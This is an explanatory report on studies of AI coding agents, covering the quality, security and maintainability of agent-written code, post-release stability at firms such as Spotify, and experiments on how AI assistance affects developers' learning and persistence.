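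Kraishan's measures of structure show no fault common to all the agents' code. Claude Code's was the most deeply nested, with a median of four levels in the added lines, compared with three for the other agents and people. It also had the most branches per line. Codex left fewer overlong lines and notes about unfinished work than people did. The typical change by Codex, Devin or a person contained no comments, while Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code usually added some.

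### Security faults

Laboratory tests had given reason to expect insecure code. As Kraishan notes, Pearce and colleagues found in 2021 that about 40% of Copilot's completions were vulnerable in situations chosen because they involved security. But they tested an early autocomplete tool without anyone reviewing its suggestions, whereas a person has at least handled code that is merged into a project.

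Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for text patterns associated with eight kinds of security weakness. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (odds ratio 0.63, confidence interval 0.47 to 0.85). Agents were less likely to write passwords or other credentials into the code (0.9% compared with 2.2%) and to use commands that run text as code (0.2% compared with 0.8%). None of the eight weaknesses was clearly more common in the agents' code.

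Codex accounts for 59% of the agent-written pull requests in this analysis, so the combined figure mostly reflects Codex. A pattern appeared in 2.5% of Codex's pull requests and 1.6% of Cursor's, but in 9.5% of Claude Code's. Claude Code's sample contained only 241 pull requests, and they were much longer than the others, so each had more code in which a pattern could appear. Per line of code, Claude Code did slightly worse than people, a difference Kraishan classes as negligible.

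Code can match a pattern without being vulnerable. One of Kraishan's patterns matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for its category about 150-fold until he corrected it. The search can also miss serious faults, such as the one in the password-reset code that revealed who was a customer. Every line of that code could look normal because the fault lay in the order of two checks.

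A lower rate of weaknesses per pull request can still mean more weaknesses in total if agents increase the number of pull requests. If a project replaced 100 human pull requests with 200 from agents and these rates held, it could expect about 5.8 with a suspicious pattern instead of 4.6.

### Why the results differ

The studies' results differ partly because they cover different tools and periods. The study by He and colleagues covers an interactive tool that most projects adopted before April 2025, while those by Agarwal and colleagues and by Kraishan cover agents that opened their own pull requests, mainly in 2025. But these last two studies both used AIDev and cover overlapping periods, so their results probably differ mainly because they measured different things.

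Teams seldom revert a working change just because it is complicated. Version B of the shop's check would pass its tests and probably stay in the code for years, so it would count as a success in a study of reverts, even though it would add 11 more points of measured complexity than version A. A hundred functions like it would make the codebase much harder to follow without raising the revert rate.

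Developers also choose what to give an agent. If they delegate clear, routine jobs and keep the risky ones, agents' changes will look safer than people's even if the agents are less capable. Kraishan acknowledges that this may explain the good results. The typical Codex change was slightly longer than the typical human one, so Codex wasn't just getting smaller jobs, but length is a poor measure of difficulty. A few lines that control who can log in may need more care than several hundred lines of translations.

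Whole-project comparisons avoid this problem because they include all the code, whoever wrote it. But the timing of adoption can distort them, as it can the output figures of Demirer and colleagues. A project that adopted an agent just before adding an ambitious feature would have become more complicated anyway.

Giving agents and people the same work could remove the difference in tasks. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, have published a plan to do this on a large scale, but no results yet. They will select from more than 628,000 issues in 450 established open-source projects, keeping only those that people resolved before 2021, so that no fix could have come from a modern agent. For each issue, they will restore the code to its state just before the fix and have an agent resolve the issue without seeing the human solution. They will then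 measure both versions with the same analysis tools.

The plan covers three open-weight models, GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5, all running in the same agent software. Coppola and colleagues expect agents to introduce more technical debt than people, but they have not yet tested this. They also plan to estimate how the debt would build up over many releases by adding the differences for individual issues to each project's real history. This assumes that the differences are additive, but in a real project a poor design decision would affect how everyone wrote the next feature.

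Even a fair test on old issues has limits. The human fixes have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training, even though the agents can't look them up. The chosen measures cover maintainability but not security or reliability. The plan also leaves out the commercial models that most developers use. Published evidence on Claude Code, the most widely used agent in the 2026 JetBrains survey, is limited too, since it accounts for only 459 of Kraishan's 37,623 pull requests.

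### Stability after release

Code can look sound in a repository and still fail once users depend on it. DORA, a research programme at Google, runs surveys on how quickly software is delivered and how often those deliveries go wrong. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) draws on responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput, which it hadn't been the year before, but it was still associated with less stable delivery.

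DORA attributes the instability to teams that have adapted for speed without improving the systems that manage changes safely. Nathen Harvey of DORA told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved first, because teams always face pressure to move faster and stability comes second. The survey can't establish this explanation. It compares what otherwise similar people report when one uses AI more, according to the passage RedMonk (2025) quotes, and unstable teams might also turn to AI for help. The survey also asks about AI in general, so the results don't isolate the effect of agents.

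The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) reports a more recent figure from DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI. In DORA's model, the change failure rate, which is the share of changes that cause a failure in production, rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI. This is part of a financial model, not a measurement of agents, but it shows how volume adds to the effect of a small decline in quality. At these rates, a team that went from 100 changes a month to 200 would have 12 failures a month instead of five, and ten of the 12 would have occurred even at the old rate.

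Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled as developers used AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company reviewed its quality controls. Podcast creators complained of repeated failures in 2026. Gergely Orosz announced in *The Pulse* that the *Pragmatic Engineer* podcast would no longer publish video on Spotify because reliability had become a low priority at the company. Spotify attributes the failures to causes other than AI-written code, although they coincided with its increased use of AI.

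Spotify's *Content Ingestion & Podcast Video Incident Report* describes the most serious podcast failure, which occurred on 24 June when the system that converts videos ran out of capacity and delayed new episodes. Tyson Singer, the company's head of technology, explains in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that a scheduled job was competing with new episodes, a recent quality improvement had increased the computing power each episode needed, and a scheduling bug had cut throughput by about 10%. Singer calls these ordinary mistakes in planning and monitoring.

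Spotify has a system that makes routine changes across its nearly 3,000 services and merges most of them automatically once they pass their checks. For more than a year, the system has also used agents to make complex changes, including a three-day update to the Java code behind its services. In 2026 an automated upgrade of a software component passed the checks, then failed in production and affected users. Singer doesn't say that AI wrote the upgrade, and conventional software had been making such changes for years. Spotify has since strengthened its safeguards and now schedules automated changes for the responsible team's working hours.

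Singer argues that AI-assisted code isn't inherently worse, and that Spotify's methods of measuring quality haven't kept up with the pace of change. In the mobile app, individual releases looked healthy while small faults accumulated. This explanation obviously suits Spotify, but it also fits the evidence from GitHub, where individual changes by most agents held up about as well as those by people, while whole projects became more complicated.

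In its account, Spotify doesn't attribute any of these failures to AI-written code. The engineer who told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated code had caused outages was anonymous, so outsiders can't check the claim. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that projects record which changes came from an agent. Without such records, even a thorough investigation of an outage may not show whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty line.

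## How agent-written code affects the next change

In an experiment that began in late 2024, developers who extended AI-assisted code by hand did no clearly better or worse than developers who extended code written without AI. Coding agents do worse when they build on agent-written code than when they build on human code: the share of tasks they solve is about 5 or 6 percentage points lower. Much of this drop comes from faults that an earlier change left in the code, and complexity scores predict it poorly.

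### Setting the same task on two versions

A complexity score is an estimate of how hard code will be to change, and researchers can test it by having someone change the code. They take two versions of the same program, one written by a person alone and one written by an AI tool or with its help, and assign the same follow-up task for each. They then compare how many attempts succeed, how long the work takes or how much code it alters. Because the follow-up task is identical, any difference must come from the starting code, the people or agents who work on it, or chance.

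Technical debt is the extra work that a change made now adds to later changes. An experiment could measure it directly, using the two versions of the online shop's check that scored 2 and 13 for cognitive complexity. Suppose 40 developers have to add a limit of ten for wholesale customers, and a coin flip decides which version each one gets. If the developers with version B take twice as long, its extra branches are adding work. If both groups take 20 minutes, the 11 extra points add no time, at least for this change. The experiment would also pick up problems that the score ignores, such as misleading names.

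The answer applies only to the chosen task and to the person or agent doing it. Code that makes a new limit easy to add may still be hard to split between two services, and code that slows down a newcomer may not slow down an agent.

### Assisted code extended by hand

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment between October 2024 and January 2025 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. Those who preferred to work with AI chose their own tools, mostly Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and produced 39 working solutions. The others produced 37 without AI.

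The median time was 30.7% shorter with AI, and the researchers estimate that habitual AI users cut their time by more than half. The researchers didn't randomly assign AI use in this phase, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The AI group had more Java beginners, which would normally have made it slower.

In the second phase, 75 new participants each extended one of these solutions without AI. This time they were randomly assigned either AI-assisted code (40 people) or code written without AI (35). The median time was 136 minutes for the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the other code, but individual times varied so much that the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. Tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups. The finished programs also had nearly the same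 average score (8.49 and 8.44 out of 10) on CodeHealth, a maintainability measure from CodeScene, the company where Borg works.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so many of the completion times are participants' own estimates. Setting up the software and learning unfamiliar Java tools took up much of the session. One participant worked for an hour and a half but thought the code changes had taken less than five minutes. If changing the code takes so little of the total time, even a large difference in how easy it is to change would barely affect that total.

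The participants' edits give weak evidence of how AI-assisted code might change over time. Those who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% in the other group, usually by adding another path to a search function that already had several. But they also removed complex functions more often (20% compared with 9%), so the overall scores stayed level.

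The amount of AI-written code could become a bigger problem than its structure. One participant with AI added 10,788 lines in the first phase, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large library, while nobody without AI added more than 660. Borg and colleagues found no sign that the next developer suffered, but they warn that code produced this easily could bloat a codebase even if each file is readable.

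The results apply to code that a developer had steered, though a few participants let their tools do most of the work. The results suggest that a large slowdown for the next developer is unlikely, but there could still be a slowdown of a fifth.

### Functions rewritten by agents

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, used agents for both steps, which let them repeat the test on hundreds of tasks. They started from four benchmarks drawn from real projects: SWE-Bench Verified, SWE-Bench Multilingual, SWE-Bench Pro and FeatBench. Each task has an issue, the code from before developers resolved it, and tests for the solution.

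The researchers deleted the bodies of certain functions in that code, kept their names and parameters, and had an agent write new bodies from a description. They kept the new version only if it passed every test the original had passed and didn't happen to resolve the issue. The agent then tried to resolve the issue twice, once in the developers' original code and once in the version with its own functions.

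The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Across four benchmarks, their success was lower on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, higher in three and the same in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM on SWE-Bench Pro, where tasks often involve several files. On the 406 tasks where all four models could be compared, Claude and MiniMax each solved 25 fewer on agent-written code, GLM solved 39 fewer, and GPT-5 solved the same number. The average loss was about 5.5 percentage points.

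Each agent made only one attempt per version, so some of the individual figures mean little. On SWE-Bench Multilingual, every model's results on the two versions differed by exactly one task out of 32. But luck should help both versions equally. In the full data, 454 pairs of attempts had different outcomes, and the attempt on human code succeeded in 64% of them. The average loss was 8.2 points for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 4.1 points for fixing bugs.

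Patel and colleagues then looked for features that distinguish the pairs in which only the human version led to success. The complexity and length of the agent's functions, compared with the originals, made no detectable difference. Changes in how the code checks its input or handles errors did. Here is an example of such a change in the shop's code:

```python
LIMITS = {"customer": 5, "staff": 20}

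# Original
def limit_for(kind):
    return LIMITS[kind]          # unknown kind: stops with an error

# Rewritten
def limit_for(kind):
    return LIMITS.get(kind, 5)   # unknown kind: uses 5
```

Both functions return the right limit for customers and staff, so they pass the same tests, and both have a cognitive complexity of zero. Suppose the next task is to give wholesale customers a limit of ten. The developer adds an entry called "wholesale", but another part of the shop calls these customers "trade". The original function stops with an error that names the unknown kind, and the developer can correct it in a minute. The rewritten function gives wholesale customers a limit of five without raising an error.

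When the agent's functions contained this kind of change, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high (confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). An AI model did the labelling, and the researchers agreed with it in 48 of the 50 cases they checked. All the features together explain only a small part of the outcomes. The AI model also reviewed 262 failures on agent-written code that behaved differently or contained extra edits. It linked 21% of them directly to those differences or edits. In 74%, the failing test was unrelated to them, and the cause remains unknown.

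The comparison may also slightly favour human code. Developers wrote the tests for the second task with their own code in mind, so a test may expect the exact error that the original function raised. Agent-written code that raised another reasonable error would fail that test even if it was well designed.

### Awkward code and inherited faults

Agent-written code can delay the next change even if it is easy to read. The limiter that kept a separate count on each of the shop's four servers was short and simple, but wrong. A developer who builds on it to show customers how many requests they have left will display a number that depends on which server answers. Version B of the shop's check works correctly, but its nested branches may be awkward to change. A team would test the limiter more thoroughly and tidy version B's code.

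Pan, Zhang and colleagues separated these two effects in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026). They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent made the first change, then attempted the second change twice, once starting from the developers' code after the first change and once from its own. It did the same for the third change, with two earlier changes in the starting code. The researchers hid the tests for each change from the agent.

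The researchers ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for a total of 1,996 pairs of attempts. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and the gap appeared in all ten combinations of system and model. The gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. To see how much luck could matter, the researchers also ran the first change twice from identical code, and the results differed by 1.8 points in the other direction.

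The gap was wider when agents also had to pass the tests for all earlier changes. The table splits the pairs by whether the agent's own code failed any of those tests before the new task began.

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Full success from developers' code | Full success from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
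| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |

"Full success" means that the new task's tests and all the earlier tests pass. About nine-tenths of the loss on new tasks comes from pairs in which the agent's code already failed earlier tests. When the agent's code passed those tests, agents building on it did about as well as they did from the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave for other agents consists mainly of failing tests.

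In one of the study's projects, a program that reads lists of differences between files, a fault spread from one change to the next. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek's model, had to add a function that accepts text, and its version dropped the line endings. Its next task was to let another part of the program accept text. It solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied its earlier method and failed for the same reason.

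The 1.9% figure understates how well agents repair faults in practice, because the agents couldn't see the failing tests and weren't told that anything was broken. In 28% of the cases with failing tests, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so it inherited missing work as well as mistakes. A team that ran its tests before merging would have caught many of these problems.

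The finding that sound agent code carries no penalty also has limits. Code passed the earlier tests more often when the tasks were easy, as shown by the success rates from the developers' code (54.3% compared with 23.7%), and awkward code may matter less when the next task is easy too. The projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the developers' own solutions typically changed only 17 lines. On the new task alone, the data are consistent with a disadvantage of up to 4 points.

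Code can also pass every earlier test and still break a later change. When an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, it replaced outdated names only in the function that the task used, whereas the developers had defined those names once for the whole file. The agent's version passed the tests for that change and the next one. But code that the developers added later relied on the old names, so 8 of the 10 tests for the third change failed. Such cases were rare. Among 619 pairs with sound starting code and an unsolved new task, the developers' code alone led to full success in 36, and the agent's code alone in 53.

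Patel and colleagues found a loss about as large as the overall one, even though their agents' functions had passed all the existing tests. This may be because the second task in their experiment was always closely tied to the functions the agent had rewritten, whereas 55 of the 200 later changes in Pan and colleagues' experiment had no functional connection to earlier ones. Patel and colleagues also used older models and included larger projects, and their biggest losses came from the benchmark with the longest changes. Neither team found that more complex agent code predicted failure on the next task. A silent default for an unknown customer is an inherited fault that no test has yet exposed.

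### One program over many steps

Two or three changes may be too few for structural problems to build up. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build 36 programs from scratch and extend each one over three to eight steps, 196 steps in total. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the design and has to build on it in later steps. For example, one program for searching source code starts with simple text searches in Python files, has to support two more languages at the next step, and later has to find structural patterns and apply fixes. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it.

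The researchers tracked two measures at every step. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function a weight:

weight = CC × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity (CC) is the number of independent paths through a function. Erosion is the share of the total weight of all functions that comes from functions with a CC above 10.

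Suppose a program has one large function with a CC of 12 and 36 lines, which weighs 12 × √36 = 72, and eight small functions with a CC of 3 and 9 lines, which weigh 3 × √9 = 9 each. The large function has half the total weight, so erosion is 0.50. If an agent adds a feature by putting four more branches and 13 lines into the large function, that function's weight rises to 16 × √49 = 112 and erosion rises to 0.61. If the agent writes two more small functions instead, erosion falls to 0.44.

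Agents usually did the former. Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, with a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 public Python projects.

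| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Public projects, average | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Agents, average over all steps | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid wasteful code | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Erosion also rose faster in the agents' code, by about 0.026 per step compared with 0.005 between sampled commits in the public projects. But a step in the benchmark adds a whole feature to a young program, while a commit to a mature project may change very little. The researchers also chose some of the 137 patterns because agents tend to produce them, which makes agents look more verbose. Nobody reviewed the agents' code between steps or asked for it to be cleaned up.

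Prompting the models with a list of bad habits to avoid made their code much cleaner. GPT-5.5's erosion fell below the average for the public projects, and its verbosity came close to theirs. The prompt also raised the cost per step by about 11% and reduced the share of steps at which all tests passed from 14.8% to 9.2%. Code quality started higher but still tended to decline from step to step, except with GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the course of the programs.

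Newer models didn't consistently write better-structured code. OpenAI's models improved, with erosion falling from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's models got slightly worse, with erosion rising from 0.70 for Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these figures may not describe the agents in use in December 2026.

None of the 15 models completed any of the 36 programs without failing at least one test. GPT-5.5 had the best result at 14.8%, which rises to 28.1% if failures carried over from earlier steps don't count. The average cost of a step more than doubled between the start and the end of a program. Messier code may have contributed, but the programs had also become larger and the requirements harder. The benchmark has no well-structured human version of each program at the same stage for comparison, so it can't show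 how much of the difficulty comes from the agent's own design.

Agents also struggle with long sequences of changes to established software. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 98 development goals, averaging 570 lines of code each, from the histories of seven open-source projects. Models that scored over 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38% when they had to keep building on their own work. The 38%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6, includes partial credit for unfinished goals. No model fully completed more than about 13% of the goals.

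The agents kept adding new features at a steady rate, but they broke old ones increasingly often. Faults accumulated faster than the agents repaired them, and work that depended on the faulty parts eventually stalled. Agents that explored the code and ran tests before moving on kept making progress for longer. Pan and colleagues similarly found that most of the damage comes from failures carried forward from earlier tasks. They note, however, that sequences like these can't separate the effects of a later task's difficulty from those of the code's state when the task begins.

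### Whether agents need readable code

One could argue that the readability of complicated code matters less once agents maintain it. Deeply nested branches strain human memory, but an agent can process a long function in seconds and doesn't get bored. Most of these experiments test this argument fairly directly, because the second worker was an agent.

The results support part of it. Agents did about as well starting from agent-written code that passed all earlier tests as from the developers' code. When they succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3% more text with the agent-written code. Pan and colleagues advise teams to keep earlier tests passing so that the code stays maintainable, and consider it unnecessary to review agents' code for style or structure.

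That advice depends on good tests. In their experiment, the hidden tests came from the projects' developers or from the researchers, who checked them against the developers' solutions. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, a wrong assumption can end up in both. Readable code can then help a person notice a mistake that no test covers. For example, anyone who knows that the shop is about to add wholesale customers can see from that line that the default limit of five is a problem.

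Structure may also matter more to agents than these short sequences can show. In an exploratory analysis by Pan and colleagues, when only the agent's code led to success, its changes tended to be simpler than the developers'. There were only 53 such cases, so this is weak evidence. The many-step experiments had no human code for comparison, and in all of them the agent extended its own work. In a real project, a different model, perhaps a much better one, may take over and tidy up the code.

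There is less evidence about human maintainers. Only Borg and colleagues had people make the second change, and the code those people received was mostly written by developers using the assistants of 2024. Patel and colleagues considered having people extend agents' code but decided against it because it would have required many developers. Their results and those of Pan and colleagues can't replace that experiment, because an agent extending a 240-line function with seven pairs of near-identical branches can add an eighth pair and pass the tests, while a person who has to approve the change, or find out why it failed, still has to understand the function.

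## What individual developers learn and forget

Developers who use an AI assistant while learning something new tend to learn less of it, according to a randomized trial Anthropic published in January 2026. Participants in the trial who asked the assistant for explanations did about as well as those who worked without one. Researchers know much less about whether experienced developers lose skills they already have. Learning and skill loss both matter for agentic coding, because whoever approves an agent's change must be able to recognize a bad one.

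### Never learned, forgotten or not used

Suppose an agent writes the password-reset limiter that keeps a separate count on each of the online shop's four servers, and a developer approves it. A newcomer might approve it because they have never learned that servers don't share memory. A developer who used to fix such faults, but has delegated them for two years, might no longer think of the problem. A third developer might still have the skill to spot it in a minute, but have read only the agent's description.

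A project's history would look the same whether a developer never learned a skill, lost it or merely didn't use it, so researchers need other evidence to tell these cases apart. They can detect a failure to learn by teaching people something new, with and without AI, and then testing them. To detect a loss, they would have to test the same people without AI before and after a long period of delegating work to it. If someone merely hasn't used a skill, it should return as soon as they try. Most of the available evidence concerns learning or behaviour on a given day, although people often cite it as evidence of loss.

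### How errors teach

The usual explanation for why delegation hinders learning is that people learn to program by making predictions and correcting them. A developer expects the code to do one thing, sees it do another and works out why. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Here is a short Trio program with two typical beginner's mistakes:

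```python
async def greet():
    trio.sleep(2)                    # should be: await trio.sleep(2)
    print("Hello")

async def main():
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
        nursery.start_soon(greet())  # should be: greet
```

The developer expects the program to wait two seconds and then print "Hello", but it stops with an error because the brackets after `greet` call the function too early, and Trio's `start_soon` needs the function itself. Once the developer removes the brackets, "Hello" appears immediately, along with a warning that nothing awaited the pause, because `trio.sleep(2)` only prepares a pause and `await` makes it happen. A developer who has fixed both mistakes has had to learn the difference between a function, a prepared call and a call that runs, while one who pastes in a correct version has no particular reason to ask why it is right.

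Boykis (2026) compares code generation to a slot machine, where the developer pulls the lever and receives a solution. Boykis thinks it takes effort to use the tool more deliberately. It may take more with an agent, because the agent corrects its own errors and the developer may never find out about them.

### The Trio experiment

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 developers who had used Python at least weekly for more than a year and had never used Trio. They randomly assigned half to work with an AI assistant and half to work without one. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. The assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window, could see the participant's code and write a complete solution on request.

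Participants had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Participants knew that a quiz would follow, but the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. They had to take the quiz without AI, and it had 14 questions worth 27 points. It tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. The researchers left out writing code because they didn't want to penalize mistakes in syntax that a developer could easily look up.

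The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01), but its size is uncertain. A rough calculation from the paper's figures gives a range of about 1 to 7 points out of 27.

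Participants with AI took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison somewhat understates the time AI saved, because four people without it ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished. Some participants with AI spent up to 11 minutes in total on their questions to it.

The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. Participants without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for participants with AI. The group without AI also ran into more errors involving Trio's own concepts. Shen and Tamkin think resolving these errors taught people to debug. The results fit this explanation, but they didn't plan the breakdown by question type in advance, and no experiment varied the number of errors while keeping everything else the same.

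Anthropic's summary describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so the disadvantage of using AI doesn't seem limited to beginners. Only four participants had one to three years' experience, which is too few to tell whether beginners lose more.

Participants who worked without AI reported learning more than those who used it, and enjoyed the tasks about as much. Several who used AI wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked.

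### Delegating and asking for explanations

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 participants with AI into six patterns of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
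| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the top three rows scored about 33% on average. The 12 in the bottom three, who asked for explanations in some form, averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. Some people had the assistant write everything, and others worked in almost the same way but then asked about the finished code. The second group spent a few more minutes on these questions and scored more than twice as high, though it had only two people.

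Participants who retyped the assistant's code by hand and those who pasted it in had similar scores, so typing the code didn't seem to matter. Retyping took longer, but a person can retype code without thinking about it.

These comparisons don't prove that asking for explanations caused the higher scores, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Strong programmers can ask about a concept and solve the rest alone, while weaker ones may have to keep asking for fixes. That would explain why the people in the third row were both the slowest and the worst on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin also grouped the patterns by score, which makes the contrast look sharper. The four people who wrote some code for the first task and delegated the second provide slightly better evidence. They did badly on the quiz largely because they had mastered none of the second task's concepts. The same people therefore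 seem to have learned less from the task they delegated than from the one they partly coded themselves, although the second task may also have been harder.

The experiment took about an hour, and the quiz came right after the tasks, so it is unclear whether the gap would have lasted. Participants received a flat fee and had no reason to care about Trio afterwards. A developer who needs a library for a new job might study the assistant's code more carefully than they did, and one with a deadline might study it less carefully.

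Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require less participation than a chat window. The website experiment by Balepur and colleagues supports this to some extent, since students with an agent knew less about their own code than those with a chatbot. But it mainly tested knowledge of one small program, and a student can know little about a particular program without being a worse programmer.

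### Giving up sooner

Delegation could also make people less willing to struggle with a problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the result. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more. Participants could skip any problem, and mistakes didn't affect their pay.

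In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked without it throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could pass that threshold with AI's help. The second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, instead used a test at the start to exclude those who couldn't do fractions. The AI group then solved 71% compared with 77%, a smaller gap, and the difference in skipping (10% compared with 7%) could have been due to chance.

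In the second experiment, how people used the assistant was again associated with how well they did afterwards. Of those with AI, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test, so existing skill probably doesn't explain much of the gap, but motivation might.

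A randomized trial in school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, provides better evidence that the kind of help matters. Students who practised with GPT-4 did worse afterwards when they worked without it, but a version designed to guide them removed part of the harm. Researchers assigned the versions, so the students' own habits can't explain the difference.

The fraction experiments did not involve programming, and ten minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. The weaker results more likely came from missed practice or from a drop in effort once the answers were no longer provided. Both could affect a developer who has to find a difficult fault while the assistant is unavailable or wrong. In a discussion of Faye's essay on the programming forum Hacker News, one developer described a junior colleague who had submitted an incorrect fix at least three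 times and treated each failure as a problem with the wording of the prompt. This is also a kind of persistence, but rewording a prompt teaches a developer little about the fault.

### Habits after adopting AI

Records of everyday work give little sign that developers stop making an effort. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from JetBrains code editors between October 2022 and October 2024. It compared 400 users of the company's AI assistant, which offered completion and chat, with 400 people who never used it. The number of characters the assistant's users typed rose by an average of 587 a month, compared with 75 for the others. The assistant's users also deleted more, and they started the debugger about as often at the end of the two years as at the beginning, while the others came to use it slightly less.

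People who used assisted coding seem to have kept practising both writing and debugging. But the researchers chose the AI users by their activity in 2024, so some of the increase may have come before those users adopted the assistant. People in the comparison group could also have used ChatGPT in a browser. Most importantly, the logs count actions but don't measure whether anyone became better or worse at them. A developer who starts the debugger as often as before may be just as skilled, or may be dealing with more faults.

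Awan (2026) looked for similar changes among people working with agents, asking whether agents lead to automation complacency, in which people pay less attention because a machine usually gets things right. The study, presented at the software engineering conference ESEM in October, used the AIDev collection to follow 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. It compared them with 228 developers from repositories without agent activity, using a difference-in-differences analysis.

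Coding effort held steady after developers adopted agents. All three measures of testing improved somewhat, and pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but this also happened in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the apparent complacency to a wider change in software development.

These results are evidence against the idea that developers become lazy as soon as they have an agent, but they don't show what happens to skill. Agents readily write tests and descriptions, so a developer may submit more of both without thinking harder about either. Developers in the comparison group may also have used AI privately, so AI could have contributed to the decline in reviewing in both groups. That decline may be limited to open-source work, since Chen and Stratton found that reviewers inside firms asked for more revisions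 after agents arrived.

### The supervision argument

Faye argues against relying fully on agents, a workflow in which the developer writes a detailed plan, leaves the implementation to agents and reviews what they produce. According to Faye, this workflow requires critical thinking and debugging skill, which developers build largely by doing the work they are delegating, so they become less able to judge the result as they delegate more.

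Faye reports feeling their critical thinking weaken within days of switching to planning and reviewing, and feeling as though they had inherited the codebase instead of helping to create it. A few days is too short to forget how to program, so this sounds more like the effect of not using a skill or not knowing the new code. Faye also argues that, even without any forgetting, a plan in ordinary language lets developers stay vague about matters such as security and performance, whereas writing code forces them to be specific.

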